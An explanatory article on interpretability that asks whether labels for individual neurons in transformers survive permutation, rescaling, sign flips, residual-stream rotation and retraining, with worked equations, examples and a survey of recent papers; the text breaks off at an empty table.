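# Are individual neuron labels stable? What permuting, rotating and retraining neural networks shows

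## What a neuron label is and what could change it

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a passage of text, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. A neuron, or hidden unit, is one unit in a hidden layer, which is any layer between the input and the output. It produces a single number for each input, called its activation, and researchers say that the neuron fires when this number is large. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly units affect one another, to improve the outputs. Nobody chooses what each neuron should respond to, so researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have to find out afterwards. They often record what they find as a label, a short description of what makes a neuron fire ("fires on years") or of what the neuron does to the output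 ("makes a year less likely as the next word").

A label applies to one neuron in one trained network. It might or might not still hold if the neurons were in a different order, if the researchers had used other texts to find it, or if the developers retrained the network. That depends a good deal on what the label describes the neuron as doing, and so on what a neuron computes.

### What a neuron computes

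Most recent work concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Attention blocks carry information between tokens, while MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks process each token's vector separately, and both add their results to the stream. Finally, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the logits determine the probabilities of the next token.

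A transformer's neurons sit in the middle of its MLP blocks. For GPT-2, a language model from 2019, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write the block as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

where $x$ is the normalised residual-stream vector, the $W$s and $b$s are learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a function called GELU, which passes large positive numbers through almost unchanged and flattens most negative ones to nearly zero. The equation is easier to read one neuron at a time. Neuron $j$ computes the single number

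$$a_j = \sigma(w_{\text{in}}^{j}\cdot x + b_j)$$

and adds $a_j\,w_{\text{out}}^{j}$ to the residual stream. The input weights $w_{\text{in}}^{j}$ settle when the neuron fires, and the output weights $w_{\text{out}}^{j}$ settle what happens when it does.

GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each, or 98,304 in total. A neuron's index gives its layer and its position in that layer, both counted from zero, so L23.945 is neuron 945 of layer 23.

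Newer models such as Llama and OLMo mostly use gated neurons, often of a type called SwiGLU. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, give the vector that one such neuron adds to the residual stream as

$$\mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x)\,w_{\text{out}}, \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gated neuron has two sets of input weights and multiplies the values they produce. The product can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the neuron can add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another.

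This makes labelling harder, as neuron 31.9634 of OLMo-7B-0424 shows. Its output weights point towards the token "again". Gerstner and Schütze expected its two input readings to share a sign most of the time, because the two sets of input weights are so similar, but 67.7% of its activations had a positive gate and a negative input reading. The neuron fired in contexts clearly related to "again" only when both readings were negative, which happened about 17% of the time. For instance, it fired on "once" where "once again" was coming. The largest positive activations occurred when both readings were positive, and they had no obvious pattern. Someone who looked only at these would have missed the neuron's connection to "again". Some researchers now label each sign of a neuron's activation separately and call the two halves poles.

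### Ways of making a label

The most common way to label a neuron is to read the inputs that activate it most. A researcher runs the model over a body of text, records the neuron's activation at every token, and looks for what the strongest cases share. The GLUScope tool does this with 45,734 texts, a little over 20 million tokens, and keeps 16 examples for each combination of signs. The method is simple, but it covers only the extremes of a neuron's behaviour that occur in those texts.

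Another method starts from a fixed list of concepts and picks the best match. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, write this as

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c \in C}\ \mathrm{sim}(f, c)$$

Here $f$ is the neuron's activation as a function of the input, $c$ marks where a concept is present, $C$ is the list of concepts, and "sim" is some measure of agreement. The score can depend heavily on which measure is used. In one of their simulations, neuron and concept are both "on" for 3% of inputs, each is on alone for 2%, and both are off for the remaining 93%. Plain accuracy is then 96%, but intersection over union (IoU), which divides the number of inputs where both are on by the number where at least one is, is only 3/7, or about 0.43. In their simulation of a rare concept, the neuron is on for 90% of the concept's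 occurrences but has an IoU below 0.02, because it is also on for many other inputs. Whatever the measure, the method can only return a concept from $C$.

A researcher can also test one property at a time. Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests, such as whether a token contains a digit or is all capitals, and scored each by how much of the variance in a neuron's activation the property removes:

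$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

In this formula, $v$ is the activation, $y$ is 1 where the property holds, $\beta$ is the fraction of tokens where it holds, and $\sigma^2$ is variance. The score is 0 if the neuron's average activation is the same whether or not the property holds, and 1 if the property completely determines the activation. For a yes-or-no property, the score equals the squared correlation between $v$ and $y$.

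In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used the language model GPT-4 to write neuron labels. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4 received five top-activating excerpts of 64 tokens each and wrote an explanation. It then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of new text, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. OpenAI did this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model.

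The newest versions use AI agents that run experiments before they write anything. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, produced descriptions of neurons in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B this way. A judge model with only the description in hand could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. (Random text is an easier contrast than near misses would be.)

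The methods above, at least in their usual form, describe what makes a neuron fire. The last method uses only the output weights. Multiplying $W_U$ by $w_{\text{out}}$ gives one number per vocabulary token, roughly how much the neuron raises or lowers that token's logit when it fires. A more direct variant forces the neuron to a high activation and records which logits change.

Input labels and output labels can differ a lot. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared them on neurons and other features of four language models. Labels from top-activating inputs were generally better at predicting which inputs activate a feature, while labels from outputs were generally better at predicting what the model writes when the feature is amplified. Combining the two usually worked best.

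For example, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" both when the prompt is about the password cracker John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The existing automatic description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

Even a label about inputs can be a stronger or a weaker claim. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) separates the claim that a neuron fires on all and only the texts that refer to a concept from the claim that the neuron plays a causal role in how the model handles that concept. In the paper's tests of the GPT-4 explanations from OpenAI's project, even those with the highest confidence had high error rates.

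### A neuron that lowers the probability of years

One neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2 Medium shows how researchers assign a label and how easily they could have assigned the opposite one.

Suppose a researcher sorts neuron activations by which token came next. Neurons of this type fire far more often when the next token is a year, such as "1970", so the obvious label is "predicts years".

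The product of the unembedding matrix and the neuron's output weights, $W_U w_{\text{out}}$, has one value for each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. Most of the values lie close together, but those for whole numbers between 1700 and 2050 are well below the rest, so the neuron makes years less likely. High kurtosis (a few values lie far from the rest) together with negative skew (those values are on the low side) marks what the paper calls a suppression neuron.

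The authors suspect that the network lowers the probability of a year where one is likely because several imperfect neurons, some pushing years up and some pushing them down, combine into a better-calibrated estimate. They think the neurons that push years down fire when a year is plausible but uncertain. This explanation is a hypothesis, but the patterns in the weights and activations are measured, and a careful label includes both: "fires where a year is likely to come next, lowers the logits of 1700 to 2050." "The year neuron" would be a poor name because the same model also has neurons that raise the logits of those tokens.

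### Four claims that sound alike

Once a neuron has a label, people use it to support quite different statements.

An **index claim** is a claim that the neuron at a given position, such as neuron 945 of layer 23 (L23.945), has a certain role. In one of the GPT-2 Medium models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, L23.945 is an "entropy neuron". When they fixed its activation at higher values, the model's next-token probabilities spread out more evenly, but the ranking of the true next token hardly changed. The claim holds for that particular set of weights.

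An **existence claim** is the claim that some neuron in the final layer has this role, without specifying its position. Every true index claim implies an existence claim, but not the reverse, because a second model could have an entropy neuron at any of 4,096 positions in that layer.

A **rank claim** compares a neuron with the others. L23.945 has the 15th-largest weight norm (the overall size of its weights) in its model, which is why it was singled out for study. A rank depends on the measure and on all the other neurons. If the weight norms of a few lower-ranked neurons grew larger than that of L23.945, its rank would fall even though it hadn't changed.

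A **share claim** gives the percentage of neurons in a whole population that are interpretable. That percentage depends heavily on the criterion. For OpenAI's 2023 project, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports that about 1,000 neurons, or 0.33%, had explanations scoring at least 0.8. Cammarata, in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, puts the figure for the same project at about 1.7% by its most generous measure. For the newer model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, but adds that this share varies with how one treats weak activations and what one counts as one thing. The 1.7% and 90% figures differ in model, tools, criterion and unit of counting, so we can't infer from them how much the neurons themselves differ.

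A share claim also does not specify which neurons are interpretable, so it could stay true from one model to the next even if every index claim failed.

### Changes a label might have to survive

The possible changes range from mere bookkeeping to building a new network.

| Change | What someone does | Does the network still compute the same function? |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | Shuffles the neurons in a layer, each with its own input and output weights | Yes |
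| Rescaling | Multiplies a neuron's input weights by a number and divides its output weights by the same number | Yes for some types of neuron |
| Rotation | Replaces the neurons' activations with mixtures of them | Yes if only the recorded activations rotate; generally no if the rotation happens inside the network |
| New labelling data | Labels the same neuron using other texts or images | Yes, since the network stays as it was |
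| Further training | Continues training from the current weights | No |
| New seed | Trains the same architecture from new random weights | No, though the new network may perform just as well |

Reordering neurons breaks claims that identify a neuron by its index, unless each label moves with its neuron. Rescaling can change a rank that depends on the size of activations, and in gated neurons it can also swap the positive and negative poles. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that flipping the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ leaves a neuron's behaviour unchanged. Rotation serves mainly as a comparison. If arbitrary mixtures of neurons get equally good labels, the neurons are not special. New labelling data matters most for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly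 unrelated things, because different datasets may bring out different ones.

Further training doesn't change a neuron's index, so comparing the neuron before and after is meaningful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model (one trained further for a narrower purpose) with the neuron with the same index in the original.

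Retraining with a new seed removes that link. The seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, chiefly the initial weights and the order of the data. Retraining means training the same architecture again from new random initial weights. Nothing in ordinary training ties a role to a position, so there is no reason to expect neuron 945 to have the same role in both networks. Whether any neuron in the new network has that role is an open question. Gurnee and colleagues compared models trained from five seeds and found that only 1–5% of neurons had a close counterpart in the others, by a threshold they chose.

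A catalogue of neurons is more useful if neurons keep their roles from one model to the next. OpenAI published explanations for every neuron of GPT-2 XL, and Goodfire, the company where Tigges and Cammarata work, has released a neuron atlas. Such catalogues take a lot of work to make, and developers replace their models often. Gurnee and colleagues write that if the same mechanisms recur across models, researchers might build something like a periodic table of them and consult it for each new model. If the details differ every time, they say, working them out by hand makes less sense, and the effort should go into automated methods that can start afresh on each model.

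## Changes to the weights that leave the network's function unchanged

An entry in a neuron catalogue, such as "L23.945 is an entropy neuron", refers to one set of weights. Many other sets of weights compute exactly the same function, and in some of them the same neuron has a different index. In some kinds of network, its weights can also be ten times larger, or its activation can have the opposite sign.

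Researchers call a change to the weights that leaves the network's function unchanged a reparameterisation or a parameter symmetry. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) defines a map $\phi$ on the weights $\theta$ as a symmetry if $f_\theta(x) = f_{\phi(\theta)}(x)$ for every input $x$.

Two networks related in this way give the same output for every input. If a statement about a neuron is true of one network and false of the other, it depends on the particular weights, not just on the function they compute. Such a statement can still be worth making, because the weights that training arrives at may be of interest.

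### Reordering the neurons

Take the MLP block from GPT-2 and a permutation matrix $P$, which is a matrix of zeros and ones that reorders the entries of a vector. Use $P$ to reorder the rows of $W_{\text{in}}$ and the entries of $b_{\text{in}}$, and reorder the columns of $W_{\text{out}}$ to match. The new block computes

$$
\begin{aligned}
W_{\text{out}}P^{\top}\,\sigma(PW_{\text{in}}x + Pb_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}} &= W_{\text{out}}P^{\top}P\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}} \\
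&= W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line holds because $\sigma$ applies the same function to each entry separately, so reordering the entries before or after applying $\sigma$ gives the same result. The second line holds because $P^{\top}$ undoes $P$.

Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, trace the study of this permutation symmetry to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. Lau and Su (2026) show in *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* that it also holds for the gated neurons of newer models, provided that both sets of input weights are reordered together. A layer of $d$ neurons has $d!$ possible orderings. For the 4,096 neurons in one layer of GPT-2 Medium, this number has 13,020 digits.

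Reordering the neurons in a layer changes only their indices. Each neuron keeps its input weights, its output weights and its activation on every text, so a researcher who read its top activations again would arrive at the same label. The label is equivariant, meaning that it moves with the neuron. Any statistic that treats the layer as an unordered collection is invariant under reordering, so its value stays the same. Examples are the number of neurons with a given label, the highest correlation that any neuron has with a concept, and the sorted list of weight norms.

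So reordering breaks only index claims, and anyone who reorders the list of labels along with the weights can repair those.

### Rescaling a neuron and flipping its sign

Some neurons use the function $\mathrm{relu}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For any positive $c$, $\mathrm{relu}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{relu}(z)$. We can therefore multiply a neuron's input weights by $c$ and divide its output weights by $c$:

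$$\frac{w_{\text{out}}}{c}\,\mathrm{relu}(c\,w_{\text{in}}\cdot x + c\,b) = w_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{relu}(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x + b)$$

The bias $b$ must be scaled along with the input weights, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains. Each neuron can have its own $c$, so a ReLU layer with $d$ neurons has $d$ freely adjustable positive factors in addition to its $d!$ orderings. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) uses this count to measure the redundancy in the weights.

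This rescaling doesn't work for GPT-2, whose neurons use GELU. GELU(1) is about 0.84, but doubling the input and halving the output gives GELU(2)/2, which is about 0.98. The mismatch shrinks for large positive inputs, where GELU is almost the same as ReLU, but it never disappears. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) reports that exact rescaling is possible for ReLU neurons and, in one particular way, for SwiGLU neurons, but not for GELU neurons.

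A SwiGLU neuron adds $\mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x)\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream. The $w_{\text{in}}$ vectors of all the neurons form the up-projection matrix, and the $w_{\text{out}}$ vectors form the down-projection matrix. Multiplying $w_{\text{in}}$ by $c$ and dividing $w_{\text{out}}$ by $c$ leaves the product unchanged. The gate weights have to stay fixed because scaling the input to Swish, like scaling the input to GELU, does not scale the output by the same factor. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) makes this point explicitly.

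Since $w_{\text{in}}\cdot x$ doesn't pass through a nonlinear function, $c$ can be negative. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) states the symmetry for any invertible diagonal matrix, so each neuron can have any nonzero factor. Setting $c = -1$ gives the sign flip that Gerstner and Schütze pointed out. The neuron's output vector changes sign, and so does its activation on every token, so the neuron's contribution to the residual stream is unchanged.

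The "again" neuron in OLMo (31.9634) could easily get a different label if we flipped the signs of its $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$, even though the model would behave exactly as before. Its output weights, which point towards "again", would point away from it. Its activations in contexts related to "again" would change from positive to negative, while most of its activations, which are negative, would become positive. A tool that showed only the strongest positive activations would therefore show a researcher different texts.

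If researchers label both poles, both labels still apply after a sign flip, but to the opposite poles. The flip can also change a neuron's label from promoting a set of tokens to suppressing it, or the reverse. In GPT-2, negative skew in $W_U w_{\text{out}}$ is a reasonable indicator of suppression, because GELU activations never go far below zero. In a gated model, a sign flip reverses the skew, so the skew is little evidence of either promotion or suppression unless we also know the sign of the activation.

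Gerstner and Schütze's way of classifying gated neurons avoids the problem. They use the cosine between $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$, where the two sign changes cancel, and only the absolute value of the cosine between $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$. One could also fix the sign by convention, for instance by requiring $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{in}}$ to have a positive cosine. But they found many neurons in which those two vectors are nearly orthogonal, and for these neurons the choice of sign would depend on a tiny difference.

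### Rotating the residual stream

Transformers have one more large family of symmetries, which changes the coordinates of the residual stream. Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates (or reflects) vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the replacements for an MLP block:

$$x \to Qx, \qquad W_{\text{in}} \to W_{\text{in}}Q^{\top}, \qquad W_{\text{out}} \to QW_{\text{out}}$$

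The neurons now receive $W_{\text{in}}Q^{\top}Qx = W_{\text{in}}x$, the same input as before, so their activations don't change. The block's output is $Q$ times the old output, so adding it to the rotated stream gives $Q$ times the old sum. The same reasoning then applies to the next block.

This works only if everything that reads from the stream or writes to it uses the same $Q$. *ARO* (2026) notes that this includes the embeddings that start the stream, every layer and the output matrix.

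Rotating a model also requires accounting for the normalisation steps between blocks. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by a measure of its length. Rotation doesn't change the length, so it doesn't interfere with this division. But RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, called a gain, and stretching particular coordinates does not commute with rotation. Multiplying the gains into the next weight matrix before rotating removes them from the normalisation step. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models with 4-bit numbers, does this, relying on a theorem by Ashkboos and colleagues. GPT-2 uses an older step, LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows how to move that subtraction into the neighbouring weight matrices, which leaves an RMSNorm.

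Rotating the stream is harmless for MLP neurons. Their activations don't change, so any label based on activations survives. The lengths of $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ and the angle between them survive too. Labels for single coordinates of the residual stream would not, since each new coordinate is a mixture of the old ones. (Rotating the hidden layer itself is a different operation and generally does change the function, because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately.)

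Unlike the rotation, absorbing the gains changes the lengths of the $w_{\text{in}}$ vectors, and absorbing the gains of the final normalisation step changes $W_U w_{\text{out}}$. Two teams could therefore get different weight norms for the same neuron in the same model if only one of them had absorbed the gains.

All networks of a given type share these symmetries, but individual networks may have more. For instance, if a ReLU neuron never fires, its output weights can take any values without changing the network's function. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes four ways extra symmetries can arise, but proves that a sizeable set of weight settings (one with positive measure) has none.

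### Why every index is equally likely to end up with a role

Reordering shows that a role *could* be at any index. To say what happens when someone retrains a network, we need the stronger claim that every index is equally likely. Tsuchida, Roosta and Gallagher (2018) argued for this in simple networks in *Exchangeability and Kernel Invariance in Trained MLPs*, and called a neuron's index "an arbitrary labeling". Yi, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved a version that covers many other architectures in *Exchangeability in Neural Network Architectures and its Application to Dynamic Pruning*.

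The argument uses exchangeability. Random quantities are exchangeable if their joint probability distribution is the same in whatever order we list them. This is a stronger condition than each having the same distribution, but it does not require them to be independent. Here $\zeta_j$ denotes all the input and output weights of neuron $j$, and $\zeta$ denotes the full list of $\zeta_j$ across neurons.

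1. Before training, the neurons are exchangeable. The usual procedure draws every neuron's weights independently from the same distribution. Some procedures make the weights depend on one another, for example by forcing them to be orthogonal, but the order of the neurons still doesn't matter.

2. One step of training commutes with reordering. The network computes the same function with $P\zeta$ as with $\zeta$, so the loss $L$ (the measure of error that training reduces) is also the same. It follows that the gradient at $P\zeta$ is just the reordered gradient at $\zeta$. With learning rate $\gamma$, a gradient step $G$ therefore satisfies

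$$G(P\zeta) = P\zeta - \gamma\nabla L(P\zeta) = P\bigl(\zeta - \gamma\nabla L(\zeta)\bigr) = P\,G(\zeta)$$

3. A whole training run is a long series of such steps, so it commutes with reordering as well. If we start with the same neurons in a different order and show them the same data, we get the same trained network with its neurons in that different order.

4. Applying a procedure that commutes with reordering to exchangeable quantities gives exchangeable quantities. The trained neurons are therefore exchangeable, and each has the same probability of ending up with any given role.

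Step 2 is written for plain gradient descent, but Tsuchida and colleagues show that the argument works for any training rule that commutes with reordering. That includes Adam, a popular method that adjusts the step size for each weight.

Suppose each training run produces exactly one entropy neuron in a layer of 4,096 neurons, and that neuron is equally likely to be at any index. If the first run's entropy neuron is at index 945, the chance that a second, independent run's entropy neuron is also at 945 is 1/4,096, or about 0.02%. With $k$ such neurons in each run, the chance that the second run has one at 945 is $k$/4,096.

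Even if every role in the layer reappeared exactly once in the second run, the roles would be in random order. On average, only one would be in its old place, regardless of the layer's size.

The same reasoning applies to the signs of gated neurons. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, notes that Adam commutes with sign flips as well as with reordering. Initial weights usually come from a distribution that is symmetric around zero, so a role is equally likely to end up on a neuron's positive or negative side. The chance of finding it at the same index with the same sign is therefore 1/8,192.

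All these probabilities are taken over many random starts. They don't imply that the neurons in one trained network resemble each other, or that a second network will have an entropy neuron at all. The argument assumes that each run produces one entropy neuron and shows only where it is likely to be.

It also needs the two runs to be independent, which they are not if they start from the same weights. Each run on its own still has a 1/4,096 chance of putting the role at index 945. But a neuron whose random starting weights favoured some role in the first run has the same advantage in the second, so the role may well end up at the same index in both. Further training of an existing model is an extreme case, since the neurons already have their roles when that training begins.

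The argument also fails if the neurons are not interchangeable. A designer could break this symmetry by giving neurons different learning rates according to their position, or by freezing a different random selection of weights in each one. However, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* that neurons can remain practically interchangeable even in some networks with weights frozen this way. Ordinary MLP blocks have no such asymmetries.

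The same argument does not apply to rescaling, because training does not commute with it. Kim's paper on training trajectories gives the example of a model with two weights that computes $ab$ and has loss $(ab)^2/2$. The model has the same output and loss at $(1, 1)$ as at $(c, 1/c)$. Adam's first step moves every weight by the learning rate $\eta$, regardless of the weight's size, so the two outputs then differ by $\eta(c + 1/c - 2)$, which is $8.1\eta$ for $c = 10$. Kim also rescaled pairs of weight matrices in a 123.8-million-parameter language model partway through training. The validation loss hardly changed at that moment, but by the end of training the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) was 3.78 points higher than that of a copy that was not rescaled.

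Developers also commonly add a penalty on large weights, and Laurent and colleagues point out that rescaling changes this penalty but reordering doesn't. The size of a neuron's weights is therefore less arbitrary than the neuron's index, because training pushes the size towards some values, even though the function alone doesn't determine it.

### An example with three hidden units

Consider a network with two inputs and three ReLU units:

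$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1) - \mathrm{relu}(x_2) + 0.5\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2)$$

Unit 1 has input weights $(1, 0)$ and output weight 2. If we multiply its input weights by 10 and divide its output weight by 10, its term becomes $0.2\,\mathrm{relu}(10x_1)$, which still equals $2\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1)$, so the network's function doesn't change.

The table compares several ways of judging which unit is most important. Ablation means setting a unit's activation to zero, and the ablation effect here is the average absolute change in the output. The averages and variances assume that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard normal variables.

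| Quantity | Unit 1 before | Unit 1 after | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-weight norm | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Output-weight norm | 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Activation variance | 0.34 | 34.1 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Input norm × output norm | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Ablation effect | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

The ranking by input-weight norm puts unit 3 first before the change and unit 1 first after it. The ranking by activation variance changes in the same way. The ranking by output-weight norm moves unit 1 from first to last. The product of the two norms and the ablation effect both give the order 1, 2, 3 before and after the change. Because we can choose a separate factor for each unit, we could produce any ranking by input-weight norm.

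Gradient size has the same weakness as a measure of importance. A large gradient means that the loss is sensitive to a component's weights, so researchers often take it as a sign that the component is important. But when we multiply one set of weights by $c$ and divide its partner by $c$, the first set's gradient is divided by $c$ and the second's is multiplied by $c$. We can therefore make their combined size as large as we like. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) uses this to prove that rescaling can produce any ranking of components by gradient size, as long as none of the gradients is zero. The theorem applies to SwiGLU neurons and to attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block.

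Kim then tested this on trained models, mostly on attention heads. In each of 66 tests on text classifiers, Kim rescaled the heads of one layer without changing any of the model's predictions, and compared the top three heads before and after. When heads were ranked by raw gradient size, the median overlap was one head out of three. Ranking by ablation effect gave the same three heads in all 66 tests, as did ranking by the size of the weights multiplied by the size of their gradient. For the SwiGLU neurons of TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, the median overlap when ranked by gradient was about 35%.

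Kim ranked the heads in one sentiment classifier by gradient size, before and after rescaling, and tested removing the 22 that looked least important in each ranking. The two sets differed in only four heads, but removing one set left the model with 94.84% accuracy, while removing the other left it with 50.92%, about chance.

It is less clear how much this matters in ordinary use. Kim checked eight publicly available models and found that their paired weights were already nearly balanced. Evening them out took factors between 0.837 and 1.077, compared with the factor of 10 in the example above. In a larger set of tests on one classifier, the average top-three overlap was 79% with mild rescaling and 51% with aggressive rescaling. However, engineers who compress models for release deliberately rescale and rotate weights, so a ranking by norm or gradient from the original model may not hold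 for the compressed version, even before any rounding of the weights. I think such rankings are usable for one fixed set of weights, if the researcher says which set.

The effect of ablating a unit depends on the inputs but not on how the weights express the function. At the input $x = (3, 1)$, removing units 1, 2 and 3 changes the output by 6, 1 and 2 respectively, so unit 3 now ranks above unit 2. These effects are the same in the rescaled network. Rescaling does matter in experiments that force a neuron to a chosen activation. An activation of 5 is high for unit 1 before rescaling but ordinary after it, so in networks that allow rescaling, it is safer to set the activation relative to the neuron's usual range.

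Kim notes that a ranking can be perfectly stable under rescaling and still identify the wrong components to remove. An explanation can also fail to be unique even when the weights don't change. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found 85 different sub-networks inside one tiny trained network that each performed its whole task perfectly (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*).

### What each symmetry does to common measurements

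In the table below, "moves" means the value stays with the neuron when its index changes. Rescaling, which applies to ReLU and SwiGLU neurons, multiplies $w_{\text{in}}$ by a positive $c$ and divides $w_{\text{out}}$ by $c$. The sign flip applies only to SwiGLU neurons. The last column assumes the normalisation gains are already absorbed.

| Quantity | Reordering | Rescaling | Sign flip | Residual rotation |
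|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | Changes | Same | Same | Same |
| Label from the strongest positive activations | Moves | Same | Becomes the label of the other pole | Same |
| Correlation with a concept | Moves | Same | Changes sign | Same |
| Activation variance | Moves | Multiplied by $c^2$ | Same | Same |
| Input-weight norm | Moves | Multiplied by $c$ | Same | Same |
| Input norm × output norm | Moves | Same | Same | Same |
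| Ablation effect | Moves | Same | Same | Same |

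## Tests that permute hidden units

Researchers shuffle hidden units for two different purposes. Some reorder the units of a single network, moving each unit's weights along with it, to check that a method of analysis doesn't depend on the order. Others take two trained networks and shuffle the pairing between their units, to find out whether units with the same index have more in common than units paired at random. (Shuffling the inputs is a separate technique, which *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses to check that similar neurons in two models really respond to the same texts.)

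### Reordering a single network

A simple check is to analyse the network, reorder the units in each hidden layer, and analyse it again. The outputs stay the same, so every label should reappear at its neuron's new index. If anything else changes, the finding depended on the order of the units. This could happen if, for instance, a researcher labelled only the first hundred units in each layer or settled ties in favour of the lower index.

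The check seems especially relevant when a language model does the analysis, because it receives the weights as one long text and might be sensitive to their order. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small trained networks and asked what each network had learned to do. Claude named the right Atari game in 14 of 20 attempts with the original order and in 6 of 8 with the hidden units reordered. In one experiment with simpler control tasks, such as balancing a pole, the scores were 6 of 20 and 1 of 8. The lower score after reordering may be due to chance, and Kundu thinks it most likely is. If 7 correct answers fell at random among 28 attempts, the reordered group would get one or none of them about a third of the time.

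Kundu calls the permutation check close to trivial for Claude, whose correct answers about Atari relied on which inputs had unusually large weights and which actions the output layer treated differently. Permuting the hidden units left the inputs and outputs in place, and the overall size of an input's weights doesn't depend on the order of the units they lead to.

Passing the check is therefore weak evidence that a reader's answers depend on what the network computes. Girish Kumar and Najan (2026) explain in *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?* that the answers might instead depend only on statistics of the weights that tend to go with certain behaviour. Reordering hidden units changes neither the function nor those statistics, so the answers stay the same in either case.

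They instead reorder only the output weights of the last hidden layer. Each unit keeps its input weights and activations but receives another unit's output weights. The statistics within each layer stay the same, but the network computes a different function. A label for what makes a unit fire would still be correct after this change, but a label for how the unit affects the output would usually be wrong.

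Girish Kumar and Najan tried this on 24 small networks, built so that a shortcut based on such statistics gave the right answer 94.8% of the time. On inputs where the rewiring changed the network's answer, the shortcut gave the new answer only 5.7% of the time. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B gave the new answer for 90.6% of these inputs and the old one for 1.0%, so it was mostly following the actual connections. The researchers needed purpose-built networks because none of the more natural cases they tried could separate the two explanations.

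### Recovering the order after a shuffle

After neurons are reordered, their old labels are still correct but of little use if nobody knows which neuron went where. In *Find the Lady*, De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2023) looked for a way to recover the original order. They were interested in watermarks, signatures that a developer hides in a network's weights to prove ownership. Some watermarks can be read only if the neurons are in their original order, so a thief could defeat them by shuffling the neurons.

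The method needs a copy of the original network. For each original neuron with weights $w_i$, it picks the neuron in the shuffled network whose weights $\tilde{w}_k$ point in the most similar direction:

$$\pi(i) = \arg\max_k\ \cos(w_i, \tilde{w}_k)$$

Matching shuffled neurons to their originals is easy if nothing else has changed, since every neuron has an exact copy, but harder if the weights have also been altered. One team shuffled the second-to-last layer of nine image and video models, then added noise, continued training, rounded the weights, or pruned them (set the smallest ones to zero).

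After extra training equal to 10% of the original amount, the method returned 100% of the neurons to their original positions in all nine models. The table lists some of the harder cases.

| Further change | Model | Error before | Error after | Neurons recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
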